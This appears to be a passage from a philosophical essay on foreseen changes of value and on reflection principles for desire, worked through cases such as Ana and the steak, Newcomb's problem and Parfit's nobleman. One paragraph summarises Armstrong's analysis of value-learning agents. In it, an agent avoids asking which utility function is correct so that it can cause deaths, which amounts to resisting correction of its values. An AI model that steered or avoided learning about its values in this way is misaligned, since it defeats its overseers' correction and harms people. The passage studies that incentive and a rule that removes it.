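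4. Given E, her present desire for A is x.
5. So on the supposition that she will desire A to degree x, she should desire it to that degree now.

Step 2 assumes that her desire for A after learning something will equal her present desire for A given that thing. This is the classical conditioning model that Bradley described, so the proof leaves out changes of taste from the start. Step 4 works because every item in E gives A the same desirability, so the average is that same number however the items are weighted. The weights matter in the averaging version because it has to combine different numbers.

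Schwarz uses a lottery to show how this goes wrong. Mary can buy a $1 ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of the prize.

| | Buying a ticket | Not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Value if she wins | $999 | $1,000 |
| Value if she does not win | −$1 | $0 |
| Value before the draw | $499 | $0.10 |

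She should obviously buy the ticket. Later she forgets whether she bought one, and then finds out whether she won. If she won, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because $1,000 is better than $999. If she lost, she will hope the same, because breaking even is better than losing $1. So she can be certain in advance that she will later hope she didn't buy the ticket, even though she is right to buy it now.

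Suppose Mary is almost sure that she will buy. She then thinks her overall chance of winning is nearly 0.5, and the expected later value of not having bought is about $500. But not buying is worth only 10 cents to her now. Both figures are weighted averages of $1,000 and $0. The $500 figure uses her overall chance of winning, which is high because she expects to buy, while the 10-cent figure uses her chance of winning if she does not buy. These chances can differ because whether she buys is evidence about whether she wins.

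On Jeffrey's definition of conditional desirability, which Schwarz uses here, the conditional version still holds. Mary will assign a value of $1,000 to not having bought a ticket only if she has won. On that supposition, not having bought a ticket means winning without paying for one, and this is worth $1,000 to her now as well.

### Foreseeing regret

The averaging version comes from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007). Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He uses the averaging version to criticise evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be, as Jeffrey's desirabilities do.

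His argument uses a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box containing $1 sits beside an opaque box, and Mary can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $10 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Evidential decision theory values taking the opaque box alone at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = $9 and taking both at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = $2, so it recommends taking only the opaque box.

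Mary later forgets what she chose and sees what was in the opaque box. Either way, she will hope she took both boxes, which would have given her $11 if the opaque box held $10 and $1 if it was empty. Before choosing, if she is fairly sure that she will take one box, she expects to find the $10. She therefore expects that she will later value having taken both at about 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = $10, but she now values it at $2. Arntzenius concludes that evidential decision theory is unsatisfactory. He argues that its main rival, causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, does not break the principle.

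Schwarz's lottery raises the same problem without a predictor, and Mary's choice there is clearly right. Breaking the averaging principle is therefore not evidence against a decision theory. Although Joyce defends causal decision theory, he also rejects the ban on foreseen regret. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, he holds that someone can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret.

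Later, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz accepts a different principle. If a person prefers one option to another given every possible answer to some question, she should prefer it without knowing the answer. He thinks this is false if "prefers" means "would find better news" but highly plausible if it means "regards as more worth choosing". Whatever is in the opaque box, Mary does a dollar better by taking both, so she should take both. The lottery does not refute this principle. If Mary wins, she almost certainly bought a ticket and would almost certainly not have won without it. She may hope she won without paying, but has no reason to think that not buying was the better choice.

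Arif Ahmed offers a counterexample in which a soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. Armour would greatly improve his chances of surviving, so he should buy it. Then a time-traveller tells him whether he will survive. Ahmed thinks the soldier should now buy the drink whatever he hears, because armour is useless to a man who will die and unnecessary for one who will live. Schwarz disagrees about the soldier who is told he will die. Without armour, that soldier should expect to die from a blow that armour would have stopped, so he can hardly be content with choosing the drink. Schwarz suspects intuitions about this case will divide as they do over Newcomb's problem. He vaguely remembers finding a proof that causal decision theory satisfies his principle, but can no longer find it.

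These disputes are about agents who gain information while their tastes stay the same. Arntzenius says in a note to the published version of *No Regrets* that his principle does not rule out foreseeable changes in taste.

### What a steak ordered in advance is worth

The lottery shows that we have to be careful what we ask Ana. Suppose we ask how welcome the news would be that she will eat steak tonight. If she orders after the talk, she will eat steak only if she remains unpersuaded. The news would therefore be evidence that the talk had failed, and it would be worth 10 to her. The average of her later values is still 7, but her answer of 10 would not show that she had ignored the forecast.

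We should instead consider a steak that she orders now and cannot exchange. If ordering it gives her no evidence about whether the talk will persuade her, the two sets of weights are the same and averaging is harmless. If persuasion would also be evidence about cattle, the steak should be worth 7 to her this afternoon, slightly more than the vegetables, which are worth 6. With the same values in each row, a chance of persuasion above 0.4 would be enough for her to order the vegetables now, before hearing the argument.

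Suppose she understands the question and still says 10. We can then ask what the steak would be worth to her now if the talk were going to persuade her. If she says 0, she accepts her later ranking as a guide but has failed to use her forecast, since a 0.7 chance of 10 and a 0.3 chance of 0 average 7. If she says 10, her answers are consistent, because she does not regard the prospect of valuing the steak at 0 later as a reason to value it less now.

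She could also say 5, perhaps because she thinks she would be persuaded partly by insight and partly by the speaker's charm. The steak would then be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. In general, if she defers to her persuaded self to degree d, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely, the steak's value now is 10 − 3d. This formula extends Briggs's idea to Ana's numbers. Van Fraassen's weaker requirement would demand little here, since every figure from 7 to 10 lies within the range of values she might come to have.

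The endorser from the previous section will also say 7, but the proof of reflection for desire does not require anyone to endorse a change of taste.

So a breach of reflection does not by itself prove a defect. If the speaker would give Ana only evidence that she would recognise as good today, she is mistaken to say 10. But if he would affect her as the drug affects the woman who thinks she can fly, she would be mistaken to say 7.

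Satisfying the averaging principle does not prove that an agent has foreseen her own preferences. The unforeseeing agent in the earlier table values the steak at 10 now and expects to value it at 10 tonight, so she satisfies the principle exactly. Her forecast is wrong, but her present values fit it. Fernando, by contrast, forecasts accurately and violates the principle. Showing that a surprised person is at fault for failing to anticipate herself therefore requires some other standard.

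### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

Some people foresee a change and take precautions against it. In Homer's story, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and keep him there however much he begs. Van Fraassen uses him as an example of someone who foresees that his opinions and values will change in a definite way. If Ulysses deferred to his later desire, he would already want to steer towards the Sirens.

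Spohn, in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, proposes a rule about belief that fits such cases. He thinks reflection applies when the person herself judges that her beliefs will change for the better. When she judges that they have changed for the worse, as after forgetting or drinking too much, she should look backwards instead. Her later beliefs, given what she believed earlier, should match the earlier ones:

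q(A | p(A) = x) = x

If we extend this to desire, Ulysses at the mast should defer to his earlier self, who ordered the crew to keep him tied there. It is easy to side with his earlier self because Ulysses will agree with him again once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, but not everyone who resists a change expects to return to their earlier desires.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and only his wife can revoke it. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and if he loses them she should think of him as no longer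 existing.

The nobleman may keep his middle-aged values for life and think his younger self was naive, so the younger man cannot count on any later self to thank him. Weighing each set of values by how many years he holds it would probably favour the older man.

The nobleman and his later self may also disagree about facts. Suppose he expects that running an estate will teach him that the peasants would do worse with the land than without it. He should then be less eager to give it away now, because he expects evidence against his plan. If he expects only to grow fond of being rich, he has no such reason. His wife's promise applies equally in both cases. He might have done better to ask her to listen to anything new he had learned about the peasants, but to ignore a mere wish to keep the land.

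MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, defends the general view that foreseen values do not bind present choices. He is replying to Thomas Nagel, who thinks it absurd that, if reasons come only from present desires, a person may have reason to prepare for something she knows she will later have reason to avoid. MacIntosh considers a person who will inevitably replace one value with an opposing one as she grows up. He thinks she should act on the earlier value while she has it and on the later value once she has that, so she never has to serve both at once.

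A person's future desires can affect what she should do now. She may already care whether her later life goes well. She may need to satisfy a later desire to get something she wants now, as when a writer who isn't hungry buys food so that hunger won't stop her working in the evening. Or she may have to plan around the desire, as she would the weather. MacIntosh imagines someone who would most like a demanding career, then a moderately demanding one, then a series of temporary jobs. She foresees a strong desire for children that would probably ruin the demanding career, so she should train for the moderately demanding one. Her present ranking of careers gives her reason to do so, even if she doesn't now want to satisfy the later desire.

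MacIntosh's view fits the non-endorser, who plans around her later taste by paying to have vegetables taken off the menu. MacIntosh leaves open whether someone who acquires a new value without good reason should act on it or on the last value she rationally held.

Ignoring later values can leave a person worse off. Van Fraassen describes a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he will exchange three marbles for one block. In a year he will give nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks, a loss he could have predicted before the first trade.

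Van Fraassen stipulated that Pierino was indifferent between the first exchange and its opposite, so a year's use of the extra block cannot make up for his loss. Pierino also cannot refuse the second exchange without contradicting the stipulation about his later values. But he could refuse the first exchange because he foresees the second. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher make a similar objection to arguments of this kind about belief, though Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered it. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments, because they depend on a possibly oversimplified theory of decision. At most, Pierino's loss shows that he should take his later trades into account. He could avoid the loss either by adopting the later exchange rate now or by making his later self keep the present one, so the loss does not show which rate is right.

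### One correct utility function

Ana would have a stronger reason to defer to her later values if they were beliefs about a question with a right answer. Pettigrew calls this approach the "One True Utility Solution" and its defenders objectivists. They hold that one utility function is objectively correct, and that how much a person wants something is her estimate of its correct utility, averaged over the functions she thinks might be correct. For example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician in a band and now wants to study particle physics. According to an objectivist, she used to be confident that the correct function assigns high utility to being a musician, and now she doubts it.

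On this view, Ana's change would be a change of belief, like that of the earlier diner who was unsure whether animal suffering matters. Her present and future selves would be trying to answer the same question, so she could treat her later answer as evidence.

In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. On one candidate function, being a soldier is worth 9, and on the other it is worth 1. Remaining a civilian is worth 5 on both. She thinks the candidates equally likely, so enlisting is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 and she is indifferent. She expects that by age 30 she will be 90% confident of one function or the other, but has no idea which. Enlisting will then be worth either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average is 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present values or her expected future ones. Pettigrew proves that this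 holds generally for an objectivist who obeys reflection for belief, provided that, whatever she does, she would learn nothing about the state of the world from learning which function is correct.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes a similar rule for agents built to learn their values. Whatever such an agent does, the probability it expects to assign later to a given utility function being correct must equal the probability it assigns now, and this must hold given any fact. Suppose an agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, can make one cake or cause three deaths, and knows that if it asks which is right, the answer will be cake. If it asks, it makes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split and causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it has reason not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or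 cause one death, it would have reason to ask. An agent that obeyed the rule would already favour cake and could gain nothing by steering what it learned.

Effie trusts the process that will change her, but Fernando does not trust the process that will make him put his children before charity. Pettigrew says we naturally assume that Fernando's shift is irrational, and on that assumption an objectivist can tell him to ignore it. The objectivist can adopt a weaker principle that requires deference to later beliefs only if they are rational and develop from present beliefs by a rational process.

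Pettigrew thinks even this is too strong. Fernando's partner, Franklin, now ranks health charities above educational ones and expects to reverse the ranking by the time he retires. He considers both rankings reasonable, and also the way he expects to move from one to the other. It seems he does not have to adopt the later ranking now. The same can be true of beliefs about ordinary facts. Suppose someone's evidence about a stock market crash permits any probability between 0.44 and 0.47, and she knows that over two hours she will drift from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything. Pettigrew thinks she can rationally remain at 0.45 for now.

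Spohn would object to the drift. He denies that people can be neutral about a change in their own beliefs, because truth is the only standard for beliefs and a change without a good reason should seem to them to be for the worse. But he accepts that people often have no settled view on whether a change in the kind of person they are is for the better. Spohn's argument does not apply to Franklin's values if those values are not beliefs.

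An objectivist can still tell Franklin to ask how reliable an indicator of the truth his later opinion is, adjust his present beliefs accordingly, and then act on them. Pettigrew illustrates this with an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people assess a hypothesis from the same evidence. Nine always agree and are always right, and nobody can predict who will be the odd one out, so each person is 90% confident of their own conclusion. If one of them meets a randomly chosen colleague, their confidence should rise to 100% if the colleague agrees and drop to 50% if the colleague reached the opposite conclusion. In neither case do they simply adopt the colleague's confidence. Likewise, Franklin might defer to his later opinion, meet it halfway or ignore it, depending on how reliable it is.

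Pettigrew's main objection is that the objectivist needs too many facts about value. He accepts some, such as the fact that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But the objectivist's solution also requires facts about whether conformity is better than self-direction, whether physics is better than music, and by exactly how much, and he finds it extremely implausible that such facts exist.

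Without those facts, the comparison with belief fails. If one person decides for a group whose members want the same things but have different beliefs, she can listen to everyone, revise her own beliefs and act on them. The members might say she judged badly, but they couldn't complain that she ignored what they cared about. If they want different things and she acts only on her own wants, they can complain that she was unfair, however carefully she listened. Pettigrew thinks the same holds between a person's present and future selves, which is why his own solution gives weight to the values of each.

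Ana's case suits the objectivist better than Blandine's, because many people who think there is no fact about whether physics is better than music think there is a fact about whether animal suffering matters. But the calculation that gave 7 requires numbers, so the correct function would also have to determine exactly how much the suffering counts against the pleasure of eating the steak. That function would have to be the same for every diner.

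## Judging whether the change should have been foreseen

The argument for fixed values ends with the criticism that Ana's foresight was defective if her new ranking surprised her. Whether this is fair depends on what she could have known that afternoon, and how hard it would have been for her to find it out and use it. We can't use reflection principles to decide, because she would satisfy them even if she wrongly expected no change.

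Her surprise is weak evidence that she should have foreseen the change. Suppose she correctly puts the chance of being persuaded at 30%. She will be persuaded on about three evenings in ten, and it may well surprise her, although nobody with her evidence could have made a better forecast. Similarly, a single rainy day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 30% chance of rain. It would take many days with that forecast to discover that it rains on, say, 80% of them and that her forecasts are mistaken.

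### What there is to foresee

Ana could foresee that the talk will change her mind, which way it will change, or the reasoning that will change it. Before a debate between a farmer and a vegetarian, she may know that she always leaves debates with a new opinion but have no idea what it will be. If only the vegetarian is speaking, she can guess the direction of any change. She doesn't need to know anything the speakers will say in either case.

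In the version of the talk that informs Ana about cattle, she can correctly predict that she will probably come home less worried about them, but it would still be a mistake to worry less beforehand. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an online essay about probability, explains that a good chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a small chance of strong evidence in the other. Here, a 0.7 chance that the probability she gives to cattle suffering falls by 1/4 balances a 0.3 chance that it rises by 7/12.

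Foreseeing the reasoning is different. Ana might know the speaker's script by heart and still not know whether it would persuade her. But if she works through the argument and sees that every step is right, she has in effect heard it already. To say that she could have foreseen her change in this sense is to criticise her for not having thought enough, which has little to do with how well she predicts herself.

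### What a perfect reasoner would already believe

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent already believes everything her beliefs imply. Ordinary probability theory includes it, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how demanding this is. Their example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who gives the claim a probability of 10% breaks the rules of probability, although 10% seems sensible for someone who hasn't worked out the digit.

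If we required omniscience, anyone who has ever learned something from a proof would be at fault for not already knowing it. We therefore can't use that standard to judge whether Ana was careless that afternoon, even if the argument against steak follows from things she already accepts.

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) proposes a weaker standard. It begins with a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking instead requires her to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one. She can know some premises, and know that they imply a conclusion, without yet having drawn that conclusion.

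By this standard Ana was coherent before dinner. She could give a probability of 5/12 to the claim that her own principles rule out steak, just as she could give 10% to the digit. She would be incoherent if she saw that they ruled it out and stayed at 5/12. Unfortunately, Hacking's standard would equally have allowed her to say 1/100. It doesn't require her to have finished the argument, but it gives her no guidance on what to expect of arguments she hasn't finished.

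Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who is 50% confident will buy or sell it for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this condition.

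"Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor learns to use frequencies where it can't yet calculate. If there is no quick way to compute remote digits of π, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference indefinitely. Ana can do the same. If she has carefully examined a dozen arguments about how to live and found that five followed from her own principles, then 5/12 is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the thirteenth does too, even if she doesn't know how it goes.

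A logical inductor also learns to trust its later conclusions. It doesn't expect its later probabilities to be higher or lower, on average, than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this is weaker than trust. Suppose someone is 50% confident of a claim and expects that further thought is equally likely to make her certain it is true or certain it is false, but believes she will be wrong either way. Her later probabilities still average 50%, though she doesn't trust them at all. A logical inductor also meets a stronger condition, which she fails. On the supposition that its later probability for a claim will exceed some level, its present probability for the claim is at least roughly that level. The condition holds only roughly because the reasoner can refer to its later probabilities only with limited precision, which is also how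 it avoids paradoxes of self-reference.

So a limited reasoner can forecast conclusions and defer to them before it has the reasoning. This is a better standard for "could have foreseen" than omniscience, because a finite mind could meet it. But we can't use it to judge what Ana could have foreseen on a particular evening. The guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account impractical. Their reasoner also never decides what to think about, whereas Ana's mistake, if she made one, may have been not thinking about the talk at all. And the theorems are about belief, so they apply to her new preference only if it came from a conclusion she drew.

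### Possibilities that never came to mind

A person who is 10% confident about a digit of π has at least considered the question. The Ana who lacks foresight may never have considered that a talk could put her off steak. Such unawareness differs from thinking persuasion impossible. The economist Burkhard Schipper explains the difference in terms of bets in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025). Someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and would bet all her wealth on that. Someone unaware of the event acts as if neither it nor its opposite had any weight. This is hard to use as a test because offering Ana the bet makes her aware of the possibility.

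Someone who was certain is easier to criticise. Under Cromwell's law, a maxim in statistics, only logical falsehoods should be given a probability of zero, because conditioning on later evidence can't raise a probability from zero. Ana hasn't broken this rule if she never gave persuasion a probability at all, not even zero.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the best-known theory of how probabilities change when someone thinks of a new possibility. The new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the odds between the old ones stay the same. Suppose Ana thinks that only a cold could put her off steak tonight, and gives this a chance of 0.1. The odds of a cold putting her off, against nothing doing so, are 1 to 9. She then realizes that the talk might persuade her, and gives this a chance of 0.3. The remaining 0.7 is still split 1 to 9, with 0.07 for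 the cold and 0.63 for neither.

The rule doesn't determine the value of 0.3, since 0.01 or 0.9 would also be consistent with the odds. The rule also applies only after she has thought of the possibility, so it can't show that she should have thought of it sooner.

Critics doubt that old odds should always be preserved. Anna Mahtani (2021) raised a problem that we can adapt to Ana. Before she thought of persuasion, "I will be off steak" and "I will have a cold" were the same possibility for her, so each had odds of 1 to 9 relative to her enjoying the steak. Now she gives a cold a probability of 0.07 and persuasion 0.3, so the chance that she will be off steak is 0.37, against 0.63 that she will enjoy it. Preserving the old odds for both descriptions would require giving persuasion no probability at all. Somebody must therefore decide which descriptions the rule applies to, because the odds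 don't determine this.

Schipper finds another weakness, which appears when agents slightly doubt their own estimates. Say Ana is 90% confident in an estimate that puts the probability of suffering at 1/2 and 10% confident in one that puts it at 2/3, and she acts on the one she trusts more. A speaker then raises a question she has never considered, such as whether animals can dread the future. There may be ten ways to combine this question with her first estimate, each of which gets 9% of her confidence, and only one way to combine it with her second, which keeps the full 10%. That last combination is now the one she trusts most, so she moves from 1/2 to 2/3 without learning anything about whether cattle suffer. This happens only because she acts on one opinion at a time. If she averaged her estimates, she would get 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after hearing the question.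 But people often act on whichever view seems most likely, and for them a new idea can change old beliefs in ways that the simple rule forbids.

A later, more general version of the theory (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) also allows a discovery to rule out states that the person used to think possible. After the talk, Ana might see no chance of the carefree steak dinner she had been counting on.

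One of Karni and Vierø's axioms is that growing awareness never alters how a person ranks lotteries over outcomes she already had in mind. A defender of fixed values therefore can't use their theory to establish that Ana's awareness grew while her tastes stayed the same. Schipper reports that an experiment he ran with Ma in 2017 failed to reject the axiom, but the subjects became aware only of extra outcomes in some lotteries, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has just heard a moral argument.

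People can also know that there are things they haven't thought of. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the puzzle that any growth in awareness takes a person by surprise, yet people seem to learn which situations are likely to produce it. Ana cannot list the arguments that have never occurred to her, but she can know that she would hear more of them at philosophy lectures than at football matches.

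Decision models can include such knowledge in several ways. Karni and Vierø (2014) let an agent assign a utility to consequences that she can't yet imagine and that may not exist. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who is aware that her picture of the world may be incomplete. She assigns a single value to learning something unforeseeable, and assigns each action a probability of surprising her, which she revises as she goes along. She could think that a talk has a 0.3 chance of overturning her views and a quiet evening at home a 0.01 chance, without being able to say what would overturn them.

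Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, prefer to ask how the surprises would affect each option. They add a catch-all column, headed "??", to the decision table for whatever the other columns leave out. An observer can sometimes infer the value a person gives an option in that column. Suppose Ana values steak at 10 and vegetables at 6 in every circumstance she can name, yet orders the vegetables in advance. If she gives the catch-all a chance of 0.3 and values vegetables at 6 there too, she must value steak there at less than about −3.3, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−3.3) is about 6.

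Ana needs some basis for the number. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she ask how someone exactly like her, but aware of more, would judge the steak, so she needn't defer to a later self who has changed for the worse in other ways. They point to similar past decisions as evidence. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin had proposed a rule of this kind for environmental interventions, under which the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think narrower classes of decisions support more careful rules. In career changes, for example, the unexpected may sometimes be moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. They regard a single generic value for surprise, like the one in *Unintended Consequences*, as a last resort.

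Suppose Ana has ordered dinner in advance of ten talks about food. She enjoyed seven of the dinners as much as she expected, but after the other three talks, something she had never thought of spoiled the meal completely, and it was something different each time. A steak ordered before the next talk is then worth about 70% of what it would be worth if she were sure to enjoy it. She would value it the same if she knew what the speaker would argue and that the argument had a 30% chance of persuading her. So nobody can blame Ana for failing to foresee the particular argument, but she should still have foreseen that some argument might persuade her.

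### Whether a loss proves a fault

A critic may say that we don't need to ask what Ana knew, because her losses show that she was irrational. Two restaurants charge the same, but one serves both dishes and the other only steak. Since she expects no change in her preferences, she sees no difference between the restaurants and commits herself to the steak, getting nothing in return. Judged by the utilities she will have at the meal, she gets 7 on average, when she could have had 8.8.

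A trader could regularly profit from this. Let one unit of utility be worth a pound, as before. Each afternoon the trader offers Ana a penny for her right to order vegetables, and she accepts because she never expects to use it. If the talk persuades her, he sells it back for £5.99, just under what it is now worth to her. He makes an average of 0.3 × 5.99 − 0.01, or about £1.79, an evening, and Ana is content with every trade when she makes it.

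This is less damaging than it looks. In the classic arguments of this kind, an agent whose beliefs don't fit together loses money whatever happens, but Ana loses on three evenings in ten and gains a penny on the other seven. The trader also has to know the 0.3, which Ana doesn't. Similarly, a dealer who recognises a valuable painting in a farmhouse can buy it cheaply from an owner who doesn't. The owner's loss shows that he didn't know the painting's value, but it doesn't show that his beliefs were inconsistent or that he should have known better.

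The calculation also measures the loss using the utilities at the meal. A non-endorser who judged by her afternoon values would say that the steak-only restaurant had kept her from making a mistake and left her 1.2 better off. So the critic needs a reason to prefer the utilities at the meal before he can call the result a loss.

Even a guaranteed loss may not show a fault. David Christensen argued in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that a bookmaker can profit from a married couple who disagree. Suppose the husband is 40% confident that it will rain and the wife is 60% confident. The bookmaker buys from the husband, for 45p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and sells the wife an identical ticket for 55p. Each spouse thinks they got a good deal, but together they lose 10p whether or not it rains. Nobody would conclude that spouses must hold the same opinions about rain. Christensen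 thinks the same holds for one person at two times. Her earlier and later opinions may both be reasonable, even though a bookmaker can profit from the difference.

A person has a reason to coordinate with her later self because she will bear the losses, but the couple would have the same reason to coordinate with each other if they shared a bank account. They would do well to talk before placing bets, and Ana to consider what she will want tonight before she sells her options. Both are advice about trading, and a person can follow it without changing what she believes or wants.

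Repetition makes the critic's case stronger. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from a reasoner, not that the reasoner be safe from every clever trader. If we apply that idea to Ana, a loss of 1.8 on one evening is almost no evidence that she should have foreseen the change. Losing £1.79 on each of a hundred evenings is much stronger evidence, because the same simple strategy keeps working against her. The trader needs only to have noticed what she ordered in the past, and she could have noticed it too.

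Foresight also takes time. In the restaurant example, knowing about the 0.3 chance is worth 1.8 to an endorser, because it would lead her to choose the longer menu. If discovering the risk would take an hour of reflection, and she values that hour at 5, she is right not to bother. This is Hacking's point about the digit of π, applied to her own tastes.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, work out when it is worth thinking about one's values before acting. Suppose the kitchen buys steak from two farms, one where the animals suffer and one where they don't, and will serve whichever a diner asks for. Ana would value a steak from the first farm at 0 and one from the second at 12, but she hasn't thought to ask, so she values "steak" at 7, a weighted average of the two. If she pauses to divide the option in two, she can order the better steak and get 12. London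 and Mohseni prove that such refinement has a positive expected value if it uses no time or other resources, the agent thinks it might reveal a difference in value, and she doesn't expect it to raise or lower her valuation of the original option on average. The gain comes from choosing the best part of an option instead of accepting the average.

When each round of thinking has a cost and the expected gains shrink, their rule is to continue while the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If three rounds have expected gains of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.4 and each costs 0.5, Ana should do two rounds, for an expected net gain of 1.7, and stop. If it would have occurred to her only in the third round that the talk might persuade her, she stopped at the right point and was still surprised.

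The rule applies to Ana only if she has some idea of what further thought would yield. London and Mohseni give their agent probabilities for how each round might turn out, and someone who doesn't suspect there is anything to find has no such probabilities, though she might still use past experience, as with the ten dinners. They also set aside changes that transform a person's preferences and consider only thinking that makes what she already endorses more precise, so a non-endorser trying to predict her own corruption would need a different theory.

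### When predicted persuasion is no reason to convert

Suppose a friend who has heard the talk and knows Ana very well tells her that it is certain to persuade her that cattle suffer. Whether Ana should believe now that cattle suffer, without going to the talk, depends on whether the speaker would have persuaded her even if they didn't.

The speakers below each have an overall 0.3 chance of persuading her when her starting probability of suffering is 5/12. They differ in how much their success depends on the facts.

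| Speaker | Chance of success if cattle suffer | Chance of success if they do not | Probability of suffering, given success | Value of steak, given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only if right | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally good on either side | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5/12 | 7 |
| In between | 0.51 | 0.15 | 17/24 | 3.5 |

If the speaker succeeds only when he is right, the friend's news gives Ana as much evidence as the talk would, and she should order the vegetables at once. If he is a skilled advocate who could have argued either side equally well, his success is no evidence about cattle, and she should stay at 5/12, even though she knows that in a few hours she will be certain that steak involves suffering. If he is somewhere in between, she should move to about 0.71, which is well short of the certainty she will feel tonight but enough to make her prefer the vegetables.

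Suppose Ana is about to attend a debate on eating meat. She always agrees with whoever spoke last, and the programme shows that the vegetarian speaks second, so she can predict that she will change her mind in favour of vegetarianism. If the organisers swapped the speakers, she would predict the opposite change with equal confidence, although the facts about cattle would be the same. Her forecast is accurate, but it gives her no reason to adopt the opinion it predicts.

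*Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches try to seem virtuous. They treated fear and calm the same way. An accuser who would draw the same conclusion from either answer learns nothing from the one he gets. Ana is in a similar position, because her advocate would have found a convincing case whatever the truth was. She sees only the case he made, like someone who hears only half of the accusers' reasoning.

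Ana need not ignore arguments from people with something to sell. If an advocate produces a proof and she can check each line, his motives don't matter, because he couldn't have produced an equally good proof of the opposite. He then belongs in the first row of the table. Moral arguments are rarely so easy to check. A speaker may make ten true and relevant remarks and leave out ten equally true ones that point the other way, and checking each remark won't reveal that bias. Ana should ask how likely she would be to hear ten such remarks if the case against steak were weak. If the speaker has had months to prepare, it may be quite likely.

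Someone else may also select which possibilities she becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a person who designs contracts for an agent with private information. The agent may make her aware of possibilities she hadn't considered, such as costs higher than any she had in mind, and may do so for his own advantage. The paper therefore notes an objection to using Karni and Vierø's rule between people with different interests: when someone has a motive for raising a possibility, his raising it may be informative. In the model, she keeps her old odds only among the possibilities that his behaviour gives her no reason to exclude.

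The vegetarian may likewise tell Ana about slaughterhouses and not mention the field mice that harvesters kill. If she has never heard of the mice, she can't weigh them against the slaughterhouses. But she can still allow for what such a speaker would leave out, just as she allowed for surprises she couldn't describe.

So even if Ana should have foreseen her change, that doesn't mean she should already have made it. The skilled advocate may be a case of this. If Ana knows that good speakers easily sway her, she has good reason to predict that the advocate will persuade her to become a vegetarian. She should then stay at home or order her meal before the talk, rather than become a vegetarian in advance.

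### A test for fault

These considerations suggest that a person is at fault for being surprised if she knew about a pattern, could have used it with little effort, and ignored it. Otherwise, she isn't at fault. None of the works discussed here proposes this test, but it requires of Ana only what a limited person could have done that afternoon.

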